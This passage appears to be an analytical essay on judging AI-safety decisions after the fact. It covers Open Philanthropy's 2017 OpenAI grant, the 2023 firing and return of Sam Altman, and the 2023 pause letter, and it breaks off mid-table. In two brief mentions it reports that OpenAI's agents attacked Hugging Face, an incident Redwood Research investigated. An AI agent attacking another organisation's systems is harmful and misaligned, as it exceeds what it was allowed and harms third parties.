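Another participant thought that money affects research less predictably than a simple delay implies, and offered a deliberately extreme model. Imagine that OpenAI's research consists of drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive AI model. The chance of at least one win in n draws is

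1 − 0.99ⁿ

The grant pays for 30 draws, but they matter only if every draw that other people's money pays for has failed. With m other draws, the grant therefore adds

0.99ᵐ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

The second factor is about 0.26. The first shrinks quickly as other money comes in.

| Other money | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with it | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26 points |
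| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 points |

The participant who proposed the urn accepted that the grant would matter little if OpenAI had access to much more money. Moskovitz believed OpenAI did, because its original backers had promised up to $1 billion.

Later disclosures make it doubtful that OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion it was promised. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion and said he would cover whatever nobody else provided. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his own lawyer put his donations at $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle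 Over OpenAI*. PBS reported from the same trial that Musk's decision to stop funding OpenAI had helped cause his bitter falling-out with Altman. The donations total about $130 million. That presumably includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, which would leave about $100 million from everyone else and make the middle row of the table the closest.

The 9.5 points also depend on the invented 1 percent chance per draw. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the grant would add 2.7 points on top of the other $100 million, because 30 more draws would probably fail as well. If it were 5 percent, the grant would add about 0.5 points, because the other $100 million would almost certainly have been enough.

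Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy because investors do not wait for a winning ball. To replace the grant, OpenAI needed only somebody willing to put in $30 million at some valuation, and a modest result might have persuaded them. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had watched it raise several rounds because people liked its story and saw it reach smaller milestones. If investors behave like this, OpenAI would still have made most of the 30 draws without the grant, perhaps some months later and with different backers, and the 9.5 points would greatly overstate the grant's effect. The urn's author answered that fundraising is predictable for companies that build products with existing methods, but much less so for laboratories trying to advance the state of the art.

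Later events support Moskovitz to some extent, since Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, about three years before its commercial breakthrough with ChatGPT. However, Microsoft was judging research that the grant had helped to fund, so its decision doesn't show how investors would have judged OpenAI in 2018 if it had had less money.

### Tracing the decisions

Evaluators of policy advocacy face a similar problem, because a campaigner is only one of many influences on a law, opponents react to what the campaigner does, and the law may pass years after the campaign has ended. Many evaluators therefore use process tracing, a method from political science. They list the steps by which the campaign is supposed to have worked and look for evidence that each one happened. If a campaigner claims to have persuaded a minister, for example, they can check whether the two were ever in contact.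 Political scientists call this a "hoop test", which a claim must pass to be true but which doesn't prove it. A note in which the minister credits the campaigner with changing her mind would be a "smoking gun", because it would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. Process tracing needs documents or candid witnesses, so it works badly when the records are private or when only interested parties have released them.

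The claim for the OpenAI grant would be that Karnofsky raised safety concerns on the board, that this led OpenAI to do something it would not otherwise have done, and that the change reduced the risk. There is decent evidence that he raised concerns. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, though he added that it is hard to establish what difference any one board member makes.

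Emails from the Musk lawsuit give a more specific example. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported Altman as saying that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, without firmly committing, and Altman had suggested $100 million. This is a third-hand account, but it passes the hoop test because it describes a board member who objected to a major decision and tried to use money to change it.

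OpenAI still set up its for-profit company in 2019, so this evidence is inconclusive. Its leaders believed they needed billions, so $100 million would have been a weak counter-offer. Karnofsky's objections may have influenced the rules that kept the new company under the nonprofit's control, but no public document shows that they did.

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment research over four years, and one forum commenter concluded that the grant had been worthwhile. Another replied that a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in 2023 would be a tiny fraction of what it would have by 2027. Karnofsky had left the board by the time of the promise, so anyone who credits the grant has to show that his influence continued after he left. It might have continued through his apparent successor, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and was on the board that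 dismissed Altman.

Most advocacy campaigns are unlikely to succeed, so some evaluators prefer to judge an organisation's whole record instead of a single attempt. That seems fair to a funder that knowingly pays for small chances of large effects. But it works only if the funder has made many similar bets, and Open Philanthropy made few grants like this one.

### Other laboratories

An evaluator can also look at laboratories that raised money under similar conditions without such a grant. According to Moskovitz, Vicarious did. Another possible comparison is Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021 with Moskovitz among the investors. Another safety-minded investor in that round later said that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much without the two of them, possibly at a better valuation.

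Both cases suggest that money was available to researchers with strong reputations. But the witnesses were describing their own investments, and an investor who worries about AI has a reason to believe that his money changed nothing. By 2021 investors had also seen what OpenAI's language models could do, which made them easier to persuade than in 2017. Vicarious shows that a laboratory can survive for years without a spectacular result, but it never had OpenAI's success, so it doesn't show that a poorer OpenAI would have reached its breakthroughs as quickly. There are too few laboratories for an evaluator to find one that differs from OpenAI only in having no Open Philanthropy grant.

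### Karnofsky's defence and the review nobody has seen

Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel 2023, *Holden Karnofsky*). He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal, but said that OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He thought it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world, and he regarded the grant as a separate question, since much of its purpose was to let the funder take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript that forum users quoted is garbled where he ranks the grant, but the sentence ends "not one of the worse ones", so he probably meant that it was one of the better ones.

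Karnofsky's comparison of OpenAI with a less careful company is an argument about OpenAI as a whole. It does little to justify the grant, because OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy's money. The grant has to be justified by the influence that came with it, and in the passage that forum users quoted, Karnofsky named no decision that his presence had changed.

In 2022 a forum user asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever published the in-depth review it had planned. The user couldn't find one, noticed that Open Philanthropy had made no further grants to OpenAI, and speculated that OpenAI had failed the renewal test. Someone else suggested that OpenAI no longer needed a charity's money because it could raise money from investors after 2019. Both explanations are consistent with the lack of a second grant. The 2017 page did not promise to publish the review, and the review's stated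 purpose was "to consider further renewal", so Open Philanthropy may never have carried it out if it had already decided against renewal.

Confidentiality could explain some of the silence. A forum commenter recalled hearing from someone at Open Philanthropy that the seat had led to positive changes and that the grant did not look like a mistake, but that non-disclosure agreements ruled out any details. Moskovitz was also unsure what he could share "for legal reasons". Board members do have duties of confidentiality, and Open Philanthropy couldn't make a review of a single board anonymous, as it did with its review of the 2015 research call, where it could hide individual projects among 37. But confidentiality doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy couldn't say whether it had held its yearly reviews, or whether it thought OpenAI had passed the renewal test. Asked in 2022 about agreements that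 forbid people to criticise OpenAI, Karnofsky replied that he had not signed one.

Readers therefore cannot check the assurance of good results, which comes from people who approved or paid for the grant. It is some evidence, because these people know things that outsiders do not, but a board member could have given the same assurance whether or not they had succeeded.

As of October 2026, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, does not appear to have published any assessment of what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Cari Tuna, the funder's chair and Moskovitz's wife, said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that the couple had backed OpenAI and Anthropic "before it was obvious that these labs would make money". According to the article, neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, which answers a question forum users had asked after OpenAI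 became a business. They do have a stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million, which they moved into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any impression of a conflict of interest.

Coefficient Giving's spending may reveal more than its statements. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Redwood published its findings, so outsiders can judge its work in a way they can't judge a private board seat. This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving regrets the seat, because its options in 2026 are very different from those it had in 2017.

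### Asking for an account

About seven years after the grant, a writer on LessWrong claimed that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety, that anyone should have expected this in 2017, and that decision-makers who face no consequences have no reason to choose better. The writer concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future", and named Karnofsky and Christiano.

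Another user called this scapegoating and cited blameless post-mortems, a practice that began in healthcare and aviation and that Google's engineers follow after system failures. The investigators assume that everybody meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They look for the causes in the system, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes and the organisation learns nothing. By this reasoning, demanding dismissals before any investigation makes an honest account of the grant less likely.

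A third user pointed out that the practice doesn't transfer easily to a large funder. Managers at Google can order an investigation and require the people involved to take part. It isn't clear who could do the same to Karnofsky or to Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field that might have criticised it. The same user argued that forbidding people to assign blame also destroys information about whose judgement deserves trust. The critic of scapegoating partly conceded, saying that demanding an investigation or an apology would have been much more reasonable.

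Part of the quarrel comes from confusing requests for an explanation with calls for punishment. Asking for an explanation is ordinary post-mortem practice, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy planned its own review. Punishment needs stronger evidence, including some reason to think the decision was bad given what people knew then. Some users thought it was foreseeably bad because good intentions usually give way to profit. Others thought a board seat at a leading AI company was well worth $30 million, and that the real mistake was failing to keep that influence later. Judging the second view requires knowing what Open Philanthropy did after 2017, the period its planned review would have covered.

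Punishing decisions that turn out badly can also make funders too cautious. One user pointed out that people notice failed grants but hardly ever notice good grants that nobody made, so funders who fear for their positions will avoid risky grants even when the odds are good. Another user proposed judging leaders by how they treated critics at the time. Leaders who admitted that the choice was difficult and listened to objections could keep their positions after a mistake, but those who had used their influence to silence opponents could not. An advantage of this standard is that outsiders can often observe such conduct, even when the board's discussions are secret.

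Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano was excluded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a podcast interview with him. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and serves on the committee that oversees safety and security. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Karnofsky's years on the board left few results of that kind, and Christiano's term will be just as hard to evaluate unless OpenAI or its board publishes what the committee asked for and what the company did in response.

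## Verdicts given before the facts are in: the firing of Sam Altman in 2023

Helen Toner, who took over Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023. People who worry about AI risk began judging the firing within days, before anyone knew where Altman would end up working. Readers can now check those judgements against nearly three years of leaks, interviews and sworn testimony.

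### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six board members dismissed Altman and took Greg Brockman, the company's president, off the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the independent directors Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. In public the four said little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to bring Altman back. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, then replaced her.

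Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $13 billion, said that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a research group of their own, as Fortune (2023) reported. On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the remaining directors resigned. Sutskever signed the letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. By Tuesday night Altman was set to return. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay, and two outsiders joined him: Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

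### Two verdicts before Altman's return

Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, a newsletter article written the Monday after the firing, argued that removing Altman would do little to slow dangerous AI and would shift power to Microsoft and Google, which might care even less about safety than OpenAI had. It also predicted that Altman would be more powerful than before whether he stayed at Microsoft or returned to OpenAI. That prediction has held up, mainly because it didn't depend on where he went.

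The LessWrong writer John Wentworth reached the opposite verdict in the *Dialogue on the Claim*. He expected Altman and the employees keenest to race towards AGI to move to Microsoft, where bureaucracy would make them far less productive. Within a year, he predicted, Microsoft would matter as little as he thought Facebook's AI group did then. He also expected OpenAI to either close or turn towards safety research. Either way, the race to build AGI would lose the lab that had arguably led it, which would delay AGI and ease competition. Wentworth thought this was about the best outcome for AI risk that corporate governance could realistically produce.

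Wentworth's partner in the dialogue doubted that Microsoft would slow Altman down, and thought he might cut through the bureaucracy and end up running much of the company, with more money and fewer restrictions than at OpenAI. Wentworth said that LinkedIn had declined since Microsoft bought it. The partner agreed but said that Instagram and Pixar had kept much of their freedom after being bought. Wentworth accepted the Pixar example but doubted that Microsoft treated its acquisitions so well. The partner also thought OpenAI had people who urged restraint, such as Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and expected them to have less influence at Microsoft.

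They also disagreed about credibility. The partner feared that outsiders would see the board as representing everyone worried about AI and conclude that such people were naive or untrustworthy. Wentworth answered that people always exaggerate the importance of their own group's loss of status, and asked for a specific story in which it led to catastrophe. The partner described a scenario in which researchers found an important alignment method that was costly to use, Sutskever and Leike found it convincing but could not persuade colleagues who resented the "doomers", and officials in Washington kept their distance.

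The partner declined to say how much more likely the firing had made such a story. The partner's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen by a factor between one and two, partly from learning about risks that already existed and partly because of what the board had done. Only the increase caused by the board's actions belongs in a verdict on the firing. If the firing merely revealed that OpenAI's safeguards were weak, an observer should become more pessimistic about AI without blaming the board.

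After a couple of hours, they agreed that a major crux was how productive the former OpenAI staff would be at Microsoft. Thirty-six hours later, one of them, presumably Wentworth, added a last line, "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly."

### The premise they shared

| Claim | Wentworth | His partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and many of his staff will work at Microsoft | Assumed it | Assumed it | They stayed at OpenAI |
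| They will be less productive there | Yes, much less | No, as fast or faster | Never tested |
| OpenAI will drop out of the lead | Yes | Doubtful | It did not |
| The loss of credibility matters little | Yes | No | Still disputed |

The crux they had worked to find turned out to be irrelevant, because the premise that failed was one they both accepted. This is a weakness of looking for cruxes, since two people searching for the point that divides them have no reason to examine what they both take for granted.

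Wentworth also argued from his "median world", the middle of the range of outcomes he expected. An event can do good in the median outcome and still do harm on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that Altman had a 60 percent chance of staying at Microsoft, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a 40 percent chance of returning to OpenAI stronger than before, which would raise it by two. The more likely outcome is good, but on average the risk rises by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). Wentworth gave no probability for a return, although *Understanding AI* had already treated it as a real possibility.

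Parts of his argument still hold. A large company may well stifle a research group, and a race may well ease if the leader drops out, but neither happened here. He and his partner both thought the board should have explained its reasons in public, and nearly everything revealed later has supported that view. The partner had predicted that Altman's group would keep most of the talent and carry on with more resources and less restraint. Something like that did happen, but at OpenAI. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

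Altman's return drew new verdicts immediately. Shear, who had just lost the job to him, called it the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders". In *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, published that week, Toby Ord disagreed. Altman had told an interviewer in June that the board could fire him and that this was important. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said. But he thought that if the board had been powerless all along, exposing this was probably good.

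### The law firm's review, March 2024

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI announced the end of the review on 8 March 2024. The lawyers concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their discretion but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

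Wentworth's partner had left open whether the directors had acted with integrity or had only been clumsy. The review's findings supported their integrity but counted against their competence. They also contradicted the assumption in *Understanding AI* that the four directors thought they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. If people had accepted the findings, they would have had less reason to blame the AI safety community.

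The review isn't strong evidence, though. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Mowshowitz doubted that the investigation was real, partly because a person the lawyers had interviewed told the Washington Post that the lawyers offered no way to share information confidentially. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the conclusion that product safety played no part in the firing. But Shear had written much the same about safety in November 2023 after asking the old directors for their reasons, and OpenAI had little motive to invent the findings that favoured those directors.

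In the same announcement, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three new directors. Mowshowitz found no sign that any of the three had ever expressed a view on existential risk. The forum writer Gwern had already concluded that Altman had won and would gradually fill the board with loyalists. This was bad news for anyone who had hoped the firing would at least lead to stronger oversight.

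### Toner's account and the departures, May 2024

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it outright. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she also said that he had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had lied to other directors in order to push her out.

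Fortune (2024) acknowledged that Altman had seemed the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" when there were no clear reasons for the firing, and that Toner's account now made a case against him. She was describing things the directors had known in November, so their silence had brought them six months of bad publicity. Her account made the firing look better justified but did not improve its consequences, since Altman was still in control.

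Sutskever left OpenAI two weeks before the podcast came out (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Others left before or after him. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12* (2025), wrote that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers had left and called this in effect a purge. He attributed the departures largely to the combination of the firing, the way Altman's allies had described it, and Altman's firmer grip on the company.

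The departures from OpenAI are the largest harm counted against the firing, but some of them would have happened anyway. A group of researchers had left to found Anthropic in 2021, with no boardroom fight to prompt them. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before the firing, and he later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. The firing may have hastened the departures and increased their number, but nobody has shown by how much.

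### Hagey's reconstruction and Sutskever's evidence, 2025

In March 2025 Keach Hagey, a journalist who published a book about Altman that year, reconstructed the episode in the Wall Street Journal. According to Mowshowitz's summary of her article, much of the directors' evidence came from Murati, and they stayed quiet publicly largely to protect her. Yet they asked her to run the company without telling her why they had fired Altman, and she turned against them.

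Hagey also gave details of the alleged lies. Altman had said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Altman had also told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz thought this last lie alone required dismissal. He argued that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened.

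Another possibility is that they honestly believed things they had not checked. On 1 October 2025 Sutskever gave evidence under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records how he built his case. The independent directors had asked for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to most of the people the memo named, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One section claimed that Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion about whether a new model needed a safety review, but Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

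The deposition weakens the memo more than it weakens the case for firing Altman. Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him McCauley said, and McCauley knew whether she had said it. Toner had looked into the safety board's approvals herself. Without the second-hand material, there is still an allegation that Altman lied to one director about another to remove a third, which would be a serious matter on any board.

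Sutskever also disclosed that, over the weekend of the firing, the directors had discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the proposal was dropped after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Nobody in the LessWrong dialogue had considered this outcome. It would have removed one competitor from the race and put OpenAI under people widely believed to have left it over safety. An evaluator could count it in favour of the decision to fire Altman only if the directors had foreseen it when they voted, and Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other.

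When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. Wentworth had made almost the same argument when he welcomed the possible end of OpenAI as a leading laboratory. Whether or not the argument is correct, a director who makes it to frightened employees gives Altman's allies good material for attacking her credibility.

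### The trial, 2026

Musk's case against OpenAI reached a jury in the spring of 2026, and several people involved in the firing testified. Toner said that no single cause had led to the firing and spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati, who in 2024 had strongly denied a report that she was a major source for the board, said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman spoke of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

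Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason to protect the company, although he also runs a competitor. His remark partly reconnects the firing with safety, because it shows that at least one director thought a company led this way couldn't be trusted to build AGI, even if the board wasn't objecting to any particular product.

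The trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company strengthened the view that the directors had real grounds for firing Altman, because three former insiders described similar conduct under oath. It did not settle whether Altman had lied. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May without ruling on their merits. Because the case was about the conversion, neither side had any reason to ask how the firing had affected the risk from AI.

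### What the directors could have foreseen

People who know that Altman was back within five days will find it hard to believe that the directors didn't foresee it. This is hindsight bias, and the remedy is to judge the decision using only what the directors knew on 16 November 2023, the day before they fired him.

In March 2024, Mowshowitz considered whether the board could have expected Altman to leave quietly. He noted that the chief executives of Uber and WeWork had lost their jobs without threatening to bring their companies down. Altman had reportedly told the board at first that he would help with the transition, and he had not fought this way when he had to leave Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had run. On this evidence, it was reasonable to expect a quiet departure.

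Mowshowitz still judged the directors' failure to anticipate the fight a massive error. Altman had a reputation for enjoying such fights. He owned no shares in OpenAI, so its collapse would cost him nothing, and the staff and Microsoft had little reason to stay with the company if he left. The directors knew that they lacked the employees' trust and were unwilling to explain themselves. Mowshowitz thought that with so much at stake, they should have prepared for the worse case, though he admitted that some of this was hindsight.

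Sutskever's deposition is a better check, because he was there. Hagey had reported that he expected the employees to cheer. He denied this, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". People with hindsight bias usually remember having known all along, so a witness who admits that the outcome surprised him is more believable. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience.

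Some criticisms of the board don't depend on hindsight. Whether or not Altman fought back, it was a bad idea to ask Murati to run the company without telling her why it needed a new leader, and to leave the memo's claims unchecked. The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Sutskever believed that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. They could not easily find out how the staff felt without warning him. But that reason no longer applied once they announced the firing on Friday afternoon, and they could have explained their decision then.

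Hindsight also affects judgements about what would have happened without the firing. People who say that the firing wrecked a working board compare the outcome with the board as it stood that autumn, but that board might not have lasted. Three directors had left without replacement, Altman was trying to remove Toner, and Sutskever testified that he had supported her removal at least at one point. If Altman would have won control within a few months anyway, the harm from the firing was the loss of those months of oversight and any extra bitterness, which is much less than critics usually blame it for.

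### Was the board powerless?

Most of the remaining disagreement is between three readings of the firing. Mowshowitz thinks the board was right to fire Altman but botched the execution. Others, including Wentworth's partner, emphasise the damage to the cause of AI safety. Ord thinks the episode was useful in revealing that the board had no real power.

The first two verdicts are compatible, because one is mainly about the decision and the other about its effects. Mowshowitz comes close to holding both. He defends the firing, and he also says that OpenAI afterwards lost its safety researchers and stopped talking about the gravest risks. Because the directors are gone and Altman is still in charge, he resists drawing the lesson that they were fools. That is a sensible priority for someone watching OpenAI, but anyone deciding whether to try something similar elsewhere also needs to know about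 the directors' foolishness.

The damage to the AI safety community's outside credibility is harder to trace. Christiano's seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit shows that the company did not permanently exclude people from the community. But he joined almost three years after the firing, when OpenAI's own agents had already attacked another company, so his appointment is weak evidence of how officials or employees regarded the community in 2024.

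Ord's reading is harder to reconcile with Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI could easily have moved on under another chief executive if events had gone differently, which implies that the board had some power and lost it through its own mistakes. If so, the firing destroyed a safeguard rather than showing that it had never worked.

The difference can be put as a condition. Let q be the chance that the board, left alone, could have removed a dangerous chief executive in a later emergency, and let s be the reduction in risk if it had done so. Let g be the reduction in risk because outsiders stopped relying on the board and built something better. The exposure is a net gain when

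g > q × s

Ord's remark assumes that q, the chance that the board could have removed Altman, was zero, so any improvement elsewhere made it worthwhile to expose the board's weakness. If q was a half, the outside response had to be worth at least half as much as a successful removal. The failure in November is evidence that q was low, but it doesn't prove that q was zero, because the directors might have won if they had had Murati on their side and published a list of reasons. If Altman was about to take over the board anyway, q was also low, and Ord's conclusion holds even though the board had not always been powerless.

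That leaves g. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time of the firing, and that same week France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of the most general models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said the drama showed the need for regulation. Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's ethical AI team, was in a way glad it had happened, because she thought it proved that companies could not be left to restrain themselves. These reactions are weak evidence that g was above zero, since Benifei already supported regulation. Stronger evidence would be a minister or legislator who had trusted OpenAI's structure and stopped trusting it because of that week's events.

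Investors also drew a lesson from the weakness the firing exposed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the Monday after it that his company would never again get into a situation "where we get surprised like this". For him, the problem was that the board had been able to act at all, and OpenAI's next board had no director known to worry about existential risk. Whoever acts first gets to repair an exposed weakness, and here the people with the most money at stake acted before regulators did.

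## Counting side effects when the stated aim failed: the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking OpenAI and its rivals to stop training their largest models for six months. None of them announced a pause, but FLI later called the letter a success because of its other effects.

### The demand and the response

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter signed by more than 31,000 people, called for an immediate pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, but work on smaller models could continue. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The letter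 also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

No developer agreed to pause. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Analytics India Magazine that less ethical competitors would overtake a company that paused alone.

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, noted in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* (Marcus, 2023) that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing FLI had proposed to pause. He didn't credit the letter, and guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that it was unwilling to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without better ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander, summarizing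 a later debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, reported that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway. If so, even a formal pause would have delayed very little.

### Why people signed

If an evaluator adds up a letter's effects across several yardsticks, a letter that doesn't change what companies do can still lower the risk in other ways. It might start a public debate, make officials more willing to speak about catastrophe, or make a later demand sound less strange. But an evaluator might add these effects only after the letter has failed at its main aim, so it matters what the organisers and signatories wanted at the time.

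In *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. They mainly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, though he admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster. The paper was written for a university course and was not peer reviewed, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. But the students asked their questions while the six months were still running, so the signatories were not making excuses for a failure that had already happened.

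FLI's own aims are less clear. In September, its president, Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. But in March, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had described FLI's "central hope" as the companies pausing to coordinate on safety. It also said the letter could help channel political will. So FLI had mentioned the wider goal in March, but Tegmark presented it as the main one only after the original goal had failed.

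### The reviews after six months and one year

FLI's first review was a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). FLI claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". As evidence, it said that since March the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread public concern. It cited no official who said the letter had prompted these steps. In its newsletter that month, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI admitted that a pause had "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

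The signatories quoted in the press release disagreed about how well things had gone. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, called the public response "mindblowing". Marcus saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. In his own article, he gave the letter some credit for the attention governments were paying to AI. He was glad it had opened the conversation but mildly regretted signing, because people had accused him of hyping AI and had misread the letter as a call to ban all AI research.

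A year after the letter, Aguirre claimed less for it. He credited it with starting a debate about a temporary halt, not the whole conversation about AI risk, and wrote that it "represented" a concern that was already growing. He conceded that the technology had advanced faster than the rules and that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. Biden's executive order, one of the three government actions he praised, lasted ten more months.

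Outside the movement, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* judged the letter by its literal request and declared that it had not worked. Axios agreed that the organisers had failed to get a pause but thought they might be succeeding in the longer term, because the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. It also noted that Aguirre had changed his goal from a six-month pause to "slowing down" AI, and that he now saw the coming British summit as the best hope of achieving this.

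### Other causes in the same months

The claim that the letter changed public opinion is the easiest to test in principle. FLI reported that 80 percent of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Tegmark cited a poll in which two thirds of respondents wanted some kind of pause, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports about 60 percent support for the six-month pause.

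These figures all date from after the letter, so they don't show whether people had become more worried. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same question before the letter came out in late March 2023 and again afterwards, before the end of May, when the Center for AI Safety published its own statement on AI risk. Tegmark said the polls had "really changed after the letter", but gave no earlier figure for comparison.

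Even a clear rise in concern would not show that the letter caused it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in the same month as the letter. Millions of people were using a chatbot for the first time, and many of them might have become worried without hearing of FLI. A pollster could compare people who had heard of the letter with people who hadn't, but the first group probably followed AI news more closely and might have worried more for that reason.

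The usual approach is to divide the credit between the causes, but this fails when one cause makes another more effective. Suppose the chance of a Senate hearing on AI risk in 2023 was as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Without the letter | With the letter |
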